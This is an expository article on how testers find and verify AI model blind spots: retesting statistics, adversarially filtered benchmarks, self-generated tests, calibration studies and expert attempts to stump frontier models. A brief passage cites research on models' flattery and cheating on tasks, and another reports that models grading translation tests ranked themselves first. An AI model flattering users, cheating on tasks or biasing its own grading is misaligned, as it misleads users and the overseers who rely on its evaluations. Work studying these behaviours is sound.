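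The tester should not count the original failure when estimating how often the model fails, because the question was selected for it. The same problem arises if the tester tries every question several times before selecting any. Suppose the model fails each of the original 1,000 questions 10% of the time. With four attempts at each, about 52 questions would fail at least twice by chance. Their recorded failure rate would be 50% or more, but on fresh attempts it would be 10%.

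Each fresh attempt needs a new conversation, so that the model can't see its earlier answer. If it fails all n of them, the tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate on the question is at least

0.05^(1/n),

which is 55% for five attempts and 74% for ten. Some systems let the tester turn off the randomness in the model's choice of words. Repeated attempts may then produce the same response every time, and rewording the question is more informative than asking it again.

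Retesting doesn't remove the failures caused by faulty tests, though, so they become a larger share of the failures that remain. If a question's reference answer is wrong, a correct response will fail on every attempt. Suppose the model with the 90% chance is tested again, but 50 of the 1,000 questions are faulty.

| Questions the model has failed every time | Faulty | Valid | Share that are faulty |
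|---|---|---|---|
| After one attempt | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| After two attempts | 50 | 9.5 | 84% |
| After three attempts | 50 | about 1 | 98% |

A tester who looks for blind spots by collecting only the most consistent failures could end up with almost nothing but broken questions. The reference answers therefore need checking, preferably by someone who solves each question without seeing the key.

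Failing one valid question ten times doesn't establish that a model is weak on that *kind* of question. To show that, the tester has to form a hypothesis about the cause, then write new variants and report the results on every valid one, including those the model gets right. Many plausible explanations fail this test. About half of those that ProbeAgent tested on sibling tasks predicted failures that never recurred.

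The variants also need independent reference answers. If the program makes the variants by swapping names and numbers in a faulty question, they will probably have the same fault, and 20 failures in a row will look like overwhelming evidence of a weakness in the model.

### Questions chosen to defeat one model

Two models, A and B, might each answer 90% of questions correctly but make unrelated mistakes. If a tester builds a benchmark from the questions that A consistently fails, A will score 0% and B about 90%. If the tester starts with B instead, the scores will be reversed. Bowman and Dahl (2021) similarly note, in a footnote to *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, that any imperfect model will do badly on a benchmark made of its own errors.

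Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 language models. They started with four ordinary benchmarks, two on whether one sentence follows from another and two on common sense, and used a program called AFLite to remove the easy questions. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the questions, using a random part of the data for each. It removes any question that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats this until there are few left to remove. The researchers ran AFLite once with each of the 18 models as the *adversary*, the model whose representations are used to filter the questions, and then tested all 18 on what remained.

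Filtering with a stronger adversary left questions that were harder for all the models. On MNLI, one of the two inference benchmarks, most of the models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%. Guessing would score about 33%.

The ranking of the models also changed from one adversary to another, especially on the inference benchmarks. This may be partly because the scores were now so close that a few lucky answers could move a model several places. But the rankings were also clearly biased against the adversary. When Phang and colleagues filtered the questions with a model and then tested a separately trained copy of it, the copy nearly always ranked several places lower than it did on the full benchmark, and never ranked higher.

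Five people had labelled each inference question, and the stronger the adversary used to filter the questions, the less those people agreed on the ones that remained. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Whichever it is, a single correct label is a poor way to grade answers to them.

The study also looked at two datasets that people had written against a live model, since writing new questions differs from filtering existing ones. In the later rounds of one dataset, ANLI, most models did no better than guessing, but RoBERTa-Large, which the writers had been trying to fool, did markedly worse than guessing. The second dataset gave broadly similar results. However, only two of the 18 models had served as live targets, which Phang and colleagues say is too few for a firm conclusion. Sheng and colleagues' test on photographs supports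 the same idea, since the attacked copy of their model did much worse than a retrained one.

All 18 models were tiny by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so these effects may be larger or smaller in today's models. The recommendation to test a wide range of models, and not to measure difficulty by the adversary's own score, is still sensible.

### Whether hard questions can rescue weak benchmarks

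Adversarial questions became popular partly because models were getting near-perfect scores on ordinary benchmarks, which made small differences between them hard to measure. As Bowman and Dahl explain, going from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes one error in 20, just like going from 80% to 81%, but takes about a hundred times as many questions to detect.

Bowman and Dahl argue that collecting failures is the wrong way to fix benchmarks. In their view, a good benchmark should test the full range of skills a task requires, have reliable labels and enough questions to detect small differences, and discourage socially biased models. Choosing questions because a model failed them doesn't by itself meet any of these requirements.

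Their main objection is that a benchmark made of one model's errors creates a bad incentive. A developer can score well on it with a model that makes just as many errors on other questions, and so is "different without being better". A developer could even aim for this, for instance by avoiding the original model's training data so that the new model makes different errors.

Selecting for failures may also reduce a benchmark's coverage, because it removes questions that test skills the adversary has already mastered. For example, if a new model can't handle simple negation but the adversary could, the benchmark may contain no questions that would reveal the problem.

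Bowman and Dahl's leading example of the approach was Dynabench, the platform on which people write questions against live models. *Dynabench* (2021), the paper introducing it, appeared in the same month as Bowman and Dahl's paper. It doesn't mention them, but it responds to similar objections. It suggests using several models with different designs to avoid depending too much on one target. To keep models from losing old skills, it recommends testing them on the questions from every round, along with good conventional benchmarks. It also recommends adding questions from natural sources, so that the evaluation covers average cases as well as the worst ones.

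The paper concedes that it can't account for models that don't exist yet, and calls this "a very valid criticism". The hope is that a group of good current models will make roughly the mistakes that future models would find hard to avoid, but the paper doesn't guarantee this.

These proposals address much of the objection about coverage. If a benchmark includes ordinary questions as well as old adversarial ones, a model that has lost a basic skill is more likely to be caught. Using several targets also makes it harder for a model to score well just by being different from one of them.

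But faulty questions become an even bigger problem if a question has to defeat every target, as in Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose 5% of candidate questions are faulty and each model independently errs on 20% of the valid ones. Then 21% of the questions that one model fails are faulty, rising to 57% of those that two models both fail and 87% of those that three models all fail. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the true increase would be smaller. Phang and colleagues also considered using several adversaries, and expected the surviving questions would still be ones on which people disagree.

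Bowman and Dahl's argument is about benchmarks for ranking models. They accept sets of questions that diagnose a particular fault, and they also see a place for contests that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several models. If every model's attackers had the same time and rules, the contest would not favour a model that nobody had attacked.

### Hard for models but fair to people

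Comparing models with people helps to separate hard questions from bad ones. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (2024) argues that ability varies among people and among models, so it is too simple to define a good adversarial question as one that a person can answer and a computer can't.

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, therefore developed AdvScore, which uses the same statistical approach as Land. A test-taker with ability β answers a question of difficulty θ correctly with probability

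P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ))),

where γ measures how much ability matters. For "What is a capital of Georgia?", γ would be near zero, because the answer could be Tbilisi or Atlanta and a knowledgeable person may well give the one that isn't in the key. The score for a question is

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ),

where μ is the chance that a skilled person answers correctly minus the chance that a skilled model does. The discount δ measures how much the predicted chances differ among expert people. The bonus κ rewards questions that separate strong test-takers from weak ones, and works out at 1 − e^(−γ).

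Suppose the skilled person has an ability of 1, and the skilled model's ability and the question's difficulty are both 0. With γ at 1.5, their chances of answering correctly are 82% and 50%, so μ is 0.32 and κ is 0.78. If δ is 0.1, the score is about 0.51. With γ at 0.1, the chances are 52% and 50%, and the score falls to about 0.03. The discount has almost no effect in the second case, because the experts' predicted chances are all close to 50%. An unclear question scores badly mainly because its μ is small.

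Sung and colleagues applied AdvScore to four datasets, using ten models from 2020 to 2024. Their own dataset, AdvQA, scored highest at 0.31, and the Quizbowl questions from *Trick Me If You Can* scored 0.13. The other two scored below zero, meaning the models did better than the people. The Quizbowl questions had the highest score in 2020, but their score fell sharply over the next four years.

The comparison between datasets is less reliable than the trend over time, because different people answered each dataset's questions. Expert trivia teams and crowd workers answered AdvQA's, while only crowd workers answered those in Bamboogle, which had the lowest score (−0.21). One of them replied "No idea" when asked who directed the highest-grossing film. That question is easy for a model but not unfair to people, and a trivia team would probably have known the answer.

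AdvScore also can't detect a mistake that people share. If the reference answer is a popular misconception, most people will match it and a well-informed model will not, so AdvScore will rate the question highly. The method also needs many human answers, preferably from experts, which makes it expensive for the questions that are hardest to check.

### What to put in a report of a blind spot

A report should give readers enough information to rule out a broken question, bad luck and selection. A report on the altered riddles might contain the following, with invented numbers.

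| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version and date, reasoning setting, no tools |
| How the tester found it | 400 questions tried on this model, 12 failures kept |
| Reference answers | Two people solved each riddle without seeing the key |
| Verifier | A person reread every response marked wrong |
| Fresh attempts | The egg riddle failed in eight of ten new conversations |
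| Fresh variants | 12 failures on 20 new altered riddles, one attempt each |
| Comparison | Two failures on the 20 original riddles, and none on the same sums without a story |
| Other test-takers | Results for four other models and for 20 people |

The number of questions tried matters because 12 failures in 400 attempts could easily be chance, but 12 in 15 could not. The failures on the altered riddles are surprising because the original riddles produced only two. If altering the riddles made no difference, a result at least as lopsided as 12 against two would occur about once in 900 times. The results on the sums rule out poor arithmetic as the cause.

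The tester should attach the questions and full responses so that others can look for valid answers missing from the answer key. The date and model version matter because a later model may not have the weakness, as happened with the Quizbowl questions.

None of these numbers shows how often the failure happens in ordinary use. The number of failures depends on how long the tester searched and how many variants of each question they made. Ten times as many altered riddles would produce roughly ten times as many failures, even with the same model and the same users.

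How often a failure occurs in ordinary use depends on what users ask. Suppose a model fails 60% of altered riddles, but only ten requests in a million contain one. It also fails 2% of unit conversions, which make up 5,000 requests in a million. The riddles then cause six failures per million requests and the conversions cause 100, although the weakness on riddles is more striking.

A random sample of real requests would give these figures, but it has to be large if failures are rare. Even 30,000 requests without a failure would only establish, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in 10,000. It usually takes less work to have a program pick out the requests of the suspected kind, estimate how common they are, and check the model's responses to a random selection of them. The program will miss some of these requests, so the tester also has to check a sample of those it left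 out.

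## Can a model find its own blind spots?

A tester needs to know the right answer to recognize a failure. When a model tests itself, as in R-Zero, it has to supply its own reference answers, even for the questions it gets wrong, which are the ones the test is meant to find. A model that always gives the old answer to the altered egg riddle would also use it as the reference answer, and so pass its own test.

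When a model tests itself, it produces both the response f(x) and the reference answer r(x), so the verifier can reject a response only if the model answers differently on two occasions. To catch a mistake it makes every time, the model needs some advantage when writing the reference answer that it lacks when answering the test case.

### Getting an answer the model couldn't give

A model can work backwards from a known answer to write a hard question. For example, it can multiply two primes, 7,919 and 9,973, to get 78,976,187, and ask for the factors. Multiplying is easier than factoring, and the integrals of Lai and colleagues similarly rely on differentiating being easier than integrating. But factoring an eight-digit number is hard for anyone without a computer, so a failure is poor evidence of a blind spot.

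Working backwards is also less reliable when the question has to be put into words. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) starts with correct solutions and writes problems to fit them, each about planning a series of decisions. It warns that writing a valid, coherent problem from a known solution is about as difficult as checking a solution to a given problem. For example, if the text of a stock-ordering problem leaves out the size of the warehouse, the known answer no longer follows.

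Running code helps with many more kinds of question. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) expresses the reasoning behind a problem as a program and then changes the program. In one competition problem, a lottery player picks four numbers out of ten, and the chance of winning the grand prize given at least two matches is 1/115. An added line of code changes the condition to at least three matches, and the answer becomes 1/25. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o got some of the problems produced this way wrong.

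With formal proofs, a model can also benefit from extra time. It could search for hours until it finds a proof that passes a proof checker, a program that confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, and then test whether it can reach the same result in a single attempt. As with code, the check covers only the formal version of the question, so someone still has to confirm that it means the same thing as the version in ordinary words.

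A model can use retrieved documents to write questions about facts it can't recall, as in Song and colleagues' search through Wikipedia. ProbeLLM's generator uses both web searches and code. Documents help less with the egg riddle, which doesn't require any facts the model lacks.

Other models can also check a model's answers to the problems it writes. In *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write 30 mathematics problems each and try to solve the others' problems. If any solver disagreed with the model that wrote the problem, GPT-5.4 examined all the answers and either threw the problem out or chose the answer it considered correct, which might not be the writer's. It threw out only 11 of the 570 problems. This check runs only when a solver disagrees, so a mistake that all 19 models share would go unnoticed.

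The contest also suggests that solving problems and writing hard ones are partly separate skills. Grok 4.20 was about as good a solver as Gemini 3 Flash, but it had the lowest rating of all 19 as an author. Being able to run code did little to help authors write harder problems. Solvers that could run code failed 21.1% of problems by authors that couldn't run it and 21.8% of problems by authors that could.

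### Disagreement between a model's own answers

The cheapest approach needs no tools. The model answers a question several times, and a program flags the question if the answers differ. Suppose the model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake otherwise. Two attempts then disagree with probability

2p(1 − p),

which is 50% when p is 0.5 and 18% when p is 0.9. When p is 0 it is zero, exactly as it is when p is 1, so the method finds unreliable answers but misses the questions that the model always gets wrong.

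*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. It calls a wrong answer *self-consistent* if 15 further samples all meant the same thing. It scores several error-detection methods by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

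| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of meanings across samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the words in the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal state | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal state | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The low score in the first row was almost inevitable, because Tan and colleagues selected the repeated errors for their lack of disagreement. The other rows are more informative. Every method did worse on repeated errors, even the classifier with access to the model's internal state. Adding a second model recovered some of the lost performance.

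Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many repeated ones. Reasoning seems to have a similar effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two sizes of the same model on five benchmarks, with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%.

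Reasoning also made the models more accurate. On average, the share of problems they got wrong in more than half of their attempts fell from 37% to 14%. A reasoning model therefore has fewer failures to find, but checking for disagreement will miss a larger share of them.

### Can a model predict what it will get wrong?

A model might recognise a hard question even if it can't answer it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) is the standard early reference. In one of its methods, shown in the third row of the table above, the model reads its own answer and judges whether it is true. The probability it gives to "True" serves as its confidence.

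A tester would prefer a prediction made before the model answers. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had models from three companies predict their success on 1,140 short, single-step programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except within the Claude family. The researchers had to turn off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could have solved the task before making its prediction.

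In a second experiment, a model chose whether to accept each of nine programming contracts, offered one at a time. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the model had an even chance of being able to complete it. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more as they gained experience, mainly because they learned that they often failed and turned down more contracts. They hardly improved at picking which ones to turn down.

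Agents also misjudge their own performance on longer tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but achieved 22%. The agents' predictions before starting a task tended to separate successes from failures better than their reviews afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. Prompting the agent to look for bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates.

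The usual summary of such results is the *calibration error*. A program groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where group b holds n_b of the N predictions. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1's error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across five agent benchmarks and three methods, always in the direction of overconfidence.

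Scale AI uses a variant that takes the square root of the average squared gap. Figures credited to the company in February 2026 cover several leading models on Humanity's Last Exam, a test by Phan and colleagues.

| Model | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 points |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points |

Gemini would have a calibration error of 50 points if it reported 96% confidence in every answer. Some of this apparent overconfidence may come from wrong reference answers in the exam, which make a model look overconfident when it is confident and correct.

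Training can improve these predictions. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent at each step of a task for its stated confidence c, using

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the agent eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. Honesty pays under this rule. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time earns 0.79 on average by saying 30%, but only 0.43 by saying 90%. In live household tasks described in text, training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12.

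On recorded tasks in three environments, the AUROC of the agent's confidence rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. A formula that used only the step number and output length did as well or better in two of the three, so part of the gain may reflect how long the agent had been struggling. But in the live tasks, the agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would probably fail. It was worse at distinguishing good and bad attempts at the same task, but that skill is less useful for finding blind spots. The agent's ability to recognise tasks it would probably fail came from an outside record of success and failure, so it didn't discover its weaknesses alone.

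Asking a model to list its weaknesses is less promising. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models were comparatively unreliable at rating their own skill from a description of a task. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which studied behaviour such as flattery and cheating on tasks, found that leading models' predictions about themselves were about as accurate for smaller models as for the models that made them. If the same is true of abilities, a model's list of its weaknesses would mostly describe AI models in general.

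### The same mistake under another name

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't check. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message says that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the sentence appears as the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. Tsui defines the model's "self-correction blind spot" as

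1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

If a model recovers from 80% of errors attributed to the user and 28% of those attributed to itself, its score is 65%. The average score for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after a model's error reduced the gap by 89.3% on average, so the models evidently could correct many of these errors. Tsui traces the problem to training data, since the usual examples for such models contain almost no corrections, while examples generated by reasoning models contain many. Training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the gap by 76%.

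A model misses most of its real errors even when it reads its answers as though someone else had written them. The planted errors don't show how well a model finds its own mistakes, because it might never have made them. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Rereading an answer this way takes little compute and is still worth doing.

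A checker from another model family often does better than a model checking its own work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. As models got stronger, they became less effective at checking themselves and more effective at checking models from other families.

### Self-Challenge: building on known failures

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *See What LLMs Cannot Answer*, gave GPT-4 a head start by showing it failures that people had already found. Their method, Self-Challenge, began with 189 such questions, with GPT-4's responses and the correct answers:

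1. GPT-4 summarised the failures as 14 patterns, each with advice on how to write similar questions.
2. It wrote 40 new questions for each pattern, ten in each of four subjects, and answered them.
3. People commented on whether each question had really caused a failure, and GPT-4 revised the patterns in the light of their comments.
4. After two rounds, the researchers had dropped the patterns whose questions GPT-4 mostly got right, which left eight.

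GPT-4 then wrote 2,400 questions on 30 subjects chosen at random from Wikipedia. The researchers removed 565 that didn't follow their pattern or had no definite answer, and four people wrote reference answers to the remaining 1,835 with GPT-4's help. GPT-4 answered 44.96% of these correctly.

One question quotes a sentence saying that Joey Votto "is known for his exceptional plate discipline and ability to get on base" and asks how many of the words have "e" as their third letter and end in "n". The correct answer is zero. Another pattern is a bias towards well-known information, which is similar to the failure behind the altered riddles.

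The result is good evidence that GPT-4 could extend a description of its known weaknesses to new subjects. It is much weaker evidence for the paper's claim that models can identify their flaws on their own, because people supplied the original failures, judged the new ones and wrote the answers. The method also worked less well with Llama 3 70B.

GPT-4's patterns also led other models to make errors. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 24.47% and Llama 3 70B scored 23.32%. The gap between these scores and GPT-4's may be misleading, because GPT-4 wrote the questions and helped with the answers. It also graded the other models, while people graded GPT-4.

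### Automated Capability Discovery: inventing the tasks

The system of Lu and colleagues starts with tasks as trivial as repeating a greeting. One model, the *scientist*, receives a sample from an archive of earlier tasks and writes a new family of tasks as a Python program containing specific examples, instructions and a scoring method. It then tries the family on the *subject*, which may be the same model, and adjusts the difficulty. The scientist discards the family if it is too similar to its nearest neighbours in the archive. Otherwise the subject attempts it several times, and the system records a capability in the archive if the subject succeeds consistently or a failure mode if it fails consistently.

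GPT-4o filled both roles for 5,000 rounds and produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about 10 cents each. A program checked the answer where a task had only one correct answer. GPT-4o judged the rest, on the theory that recognising a good solution is often easier than producing one.

Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed with human scores fairly well, with an F1 of 0.86, but agreement was lower on tasks that people rated very difficult. The automatic scoring was also slightly lenient, so it can miss some of the failures the search is meant to find.

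One published example shows how hard it is for a model to check itself. GPT-4o had to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, and Lu and colleagues count this as a puzzling failure. But capitalising the words had already changed "dog" to "Dog", so a strictly literal reader would have nothing to replace.

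The second example is supposed to show surprisingly good spatial reasoning. GPT-4o was given three views of an object and had to describe it. The front view shows a square four units high with a three-unit triangle on top, so the object is seven units high, but in the side view it is only five. No object fits both views, yet GPT-4o described one and got credit for it. Neither example is much evidence about the other 1,328 tasks, but a person with a pencil could find both problems in a minute.

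### The advantage of writing the test

Even valid questions can favour the model that wrote them. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests and take one another's. Because some tests are harder than others, they divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. A model's *self-bias* is this ratio on its own test minus the ratio on a human-written test. For example, a model that scores 20% above the reference average on its own test and 10% above it on the human-written one has a self-bias of 0.1.

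The average was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues measured three possible sources separately. In mathematics, a model's wrong reference answers gave it an advantage of 0.092, its choice of topics 0.025 and its style of writing 0.021. (For the topics, OpenAI's o3-mini stood in for human annotators.)

Wrong reference answers can favor the model that wrote them. Suppose two models each get 80% of questions right, and the first writes the reference answers. If it repeats its mistakes when it takes the test, it scores 100%. If the second model's mistakes are unrelated, it scores about 64%, plus a little for questions where both models happen to give the same wrong answer. The first model looks far better even though both are equally accurate, and the test detects none of the first model's mistakes.

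Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias by combining the work of several models. The models pooled their topics, reworded one another's questions and compared answers before settling on a reference answer. The combined test gave more weight to question-writing models whose results agreed with the overall results. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.833 with scores on human-made tests, up from 0.655.

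Self-bias can also enter through grading. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied translation, where a model can both write the test and judge the results. A model gained an advantage from either role, and a larger one from doing both. Every model ranked itself first, regardless of how the others ranked it. More varied source texts reduced the bias but did not remove it.

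### Choosing who writes the answers

Self-testing is cheap and requires no access to a rival's model. It may also be the only option for a developer whose model is well ahead of all others, if nothing else can write questions hard enough for it. A model can find its unreliable answers by answering the same question repeatedly and checking whether the answers differ. It can also turn one known failure into hundreds of similar questions and write the programs that score the answers.

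The argument for using a different model is that it makes different mistakes. Qwen2.5 14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to some questions, and Llama 3.1 70B repeatedly gave that same answer to only 9.6% of them. The second model doesn't have to be larger. In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, adding a 3-billion-parameter model from another family raised the AUROC for detecting a 7-billion-parameter model's repeated errors from 0.825 to 0.845, while adding a 70-billion-parameter model raised it to 0.879.

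Programs, documents and people are most useful for finding mistakes that all the models share. External constraints also seem to prevent failures better than self-knowledge does. *MIRROR* (2026) reports that models had some idea of their strong and weak subjects but didn't act on it. Showing them their calibration scores made no significant difference, while an external constraint cut the rate of confident failures from 60% to 14%.

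It is sensible to have the target model write the questions and something else supply the answers, but this does not settle where to look for weaknesses. A model that mistakes the altered egg riddle for the original has no indication of a weakness there, although it could probably write dozens of similar riddles once somebody had pointed out the first.

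## How much harder has it become for a person to stump a model?

A model can turn one altered riddle into dozens, but a person still has to find the first one. In 2021, Mechanical Turk workers could find a question that fooled a leading vision model in about four minutes. The effort needed today depends on how much work each attempt takes, how often the model fails, and how many apparent failures are confirmed when checked.

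### The price of a usable stumper

If an attempt costs a, the model fails it with probability p, and a failure turns out to be valid with probability v, the average cost of a usable stumper is

cost = a / (p × v).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt by an expert costs $100, the model fails 30% of attempts, and 70% of those failures are valid. Each valid stumper then costs about $476. If a stronger model fails only 3% of attempts and 30% of those failures are valid, the cost rises to about $11,100. The lower failure rate makes each stumper ten times as expensive, and the lower validity multiplies the cost by another 2.3. Failure rate and validity are likely to fall together, because faulty questions make up a larger share of the failures as a model improves.

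The formula leaves out the cost of checking each failure. If that cost is c, the total is (a / p + c) / v. At $200 a check, the two figures rise to about $760 and $11,800, so in the second case checking adds much less to the total than the search does. Checking a long mathematical proof can cost far more than $200.

### What the measurements show

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) measured the effort needed to fool increasingly strong models over three rounds. Each worker received a passage and a label, and had to write a sentence that fitted the label but that the model would label differently. One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. That follows from the passage, but the model labelled it as something that might or might not be true.

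At least two other people had to confirm the label before a failure counted. After each round, the researchers added the new sentences to the training data and trained a stronger target. From the second round on, they switched at random between several copies of the target so workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy.

| Round | Failures claimed | Failures confirmed | Average tries | Average time per confirmed failure |
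|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
| 3, all passages | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 seconds |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | 14.8% | 6.9% | 7.4 | 337 seconds |

A worker needed about 5.5 sentences for each confirmed failure in the first round and about 12 in the second, because both probabilities in the formula fell. The share of attempts that seemed to fool the model dropped from 30% to 17%, and the share of those attempts that other people confirmed dropped from 62% to 49%.

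The earlier rounds used only Wikipedia, but the third added news, fiction and other kinds of text, so the last row is the best comparison with the earlier rounds. The average number of tries slightly overstates the increase in difficulty. Workers were limited to five tries per passage in the first round and ten in the later ones, so the average would probably have risen even against the same model.

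A newer model isn't always harder to fool, because the kind of task can matter more than the year. Sheng and colleagues point out that their workers had a confirmed success rate of 37.7% on photographs in 2021, about four times the overall rate of 9.5% in the 2019 study.

There is less evidence about recent models. In *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information interviewed an expert who was paid to find linguistics tasks that OpenAI's models couldn't do. He found three or four a week with o3, but one or two with GPT-5, which came out in the summer of 2025. If he worked the same hours and OpenAI accepted tasks by the same standard, each task took him a little over twice as long with GPT-5.

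That is one person's recollection of his work in one field. He may have used up his best ideas on o3, or his employer may have become stricter about what counted. The direction of the change is believable, but we can't use his account to estimate how quickly the work is getting harder for experts in general.

Some evidence from 2026 comes from First Proof, a non-profit project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own unpublished research. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert recalls that she and the other contributors prepared about 20 problems for the second batch and tried them on public models first. One contributor found that the models could solve his problem once he had phrased it suitably. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that they dropped two candidates at this stage because both results followed quickly from existing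 work.

In April 2026, a mathematician with an unpublished result could usually still stump a public model. But the models had only 30 minutes for each problem, and the contributors couldn't test the problems on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because it wasn't available on terms that kept them private.

### From exam questions to research

Soon after Humanity's Last Exam was released, the best model score rose from 9.1% to 26.6% within weeks (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *UQ*). OpenAI's Deep Research, which could search the web, achieved the higher score, so the increase doesn't reflect better reasoning alone. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 45.9%. Some of the exam's reference answers are wrong, so a model could master the subject matter and still score well below 100%.

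Models have gone from solving few of the problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set, to solving nearly all of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims 98% for the model of that name, released in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems in June 2026, so part of the rise may come from those corrections.

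OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. That access doesn't seem to explain GPT-5.4 Pro's score, since it solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones OpenAI hadn't seen.

*First Proof* (2026) was meant to avoid the artificiality of exams. Its problems test the last stage of research, when mathematicians already know what they want to prove. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems in the first batch, in February 2026. Some of the other answers were nearly impossible to check, and it wasn't always clear how much people had helped.

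For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues therefore ran four systems without human help and recruited 30 expert referees. At least one system produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems. The public models had failed on all ten in April, so most of the problems stumped AI for about five weeks. The new systems probably did better mainly because they were more powerful and had up to 24 hours, not because the models had improved in the meantime.

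In 2018, a Quizbowl writer could keep a model from recognizing Brahms by giving the title of one piece in German. Disguising a familiar idea has since become much harder, as one of the seven problems shows. Richard Schwartz had spent about four years, on and off, proving a conjecture about the shortest strip of paper that can form a Möbius band. For First Proof, he restated the problem using a different class of maps so that a model couldn't just apply his published theorem. Three of the four systems still solved it by adapting his proof to the new setting.

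The systems did worst on Larry Guth's problem in metric geometry, where none made substantial progress. Guth estimated that the problem took him about two weeks at a third of his working time, or three to four full days. Three other mathematicians needed four to five weeks for a problem about random processes, but one system solved it by a new route that impressed the referees. Two examples don't establish a rule, but they suggest that a writer can't rely on how long a problem took people to predict whether a model will fail it.

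Guth's problem may also have stumped models only briefly. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz later solved it, along with eight others and part of the tenth. But a model checked those proofs, and First Proof had already published the human solutions.

In October, First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third batch. ProofCouncil, a program that makes many calls to OpenAI's models and checks their work, solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. Each problem was solved by at least one system. In the second batch, ProofCouncil had solved seven problems and OpenAI's entry at the time, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, had solved five. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the two batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.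 The organisers had also raised the maximum length of the human proofs from five pages in the first batch to eight in the second and 12 in the third.

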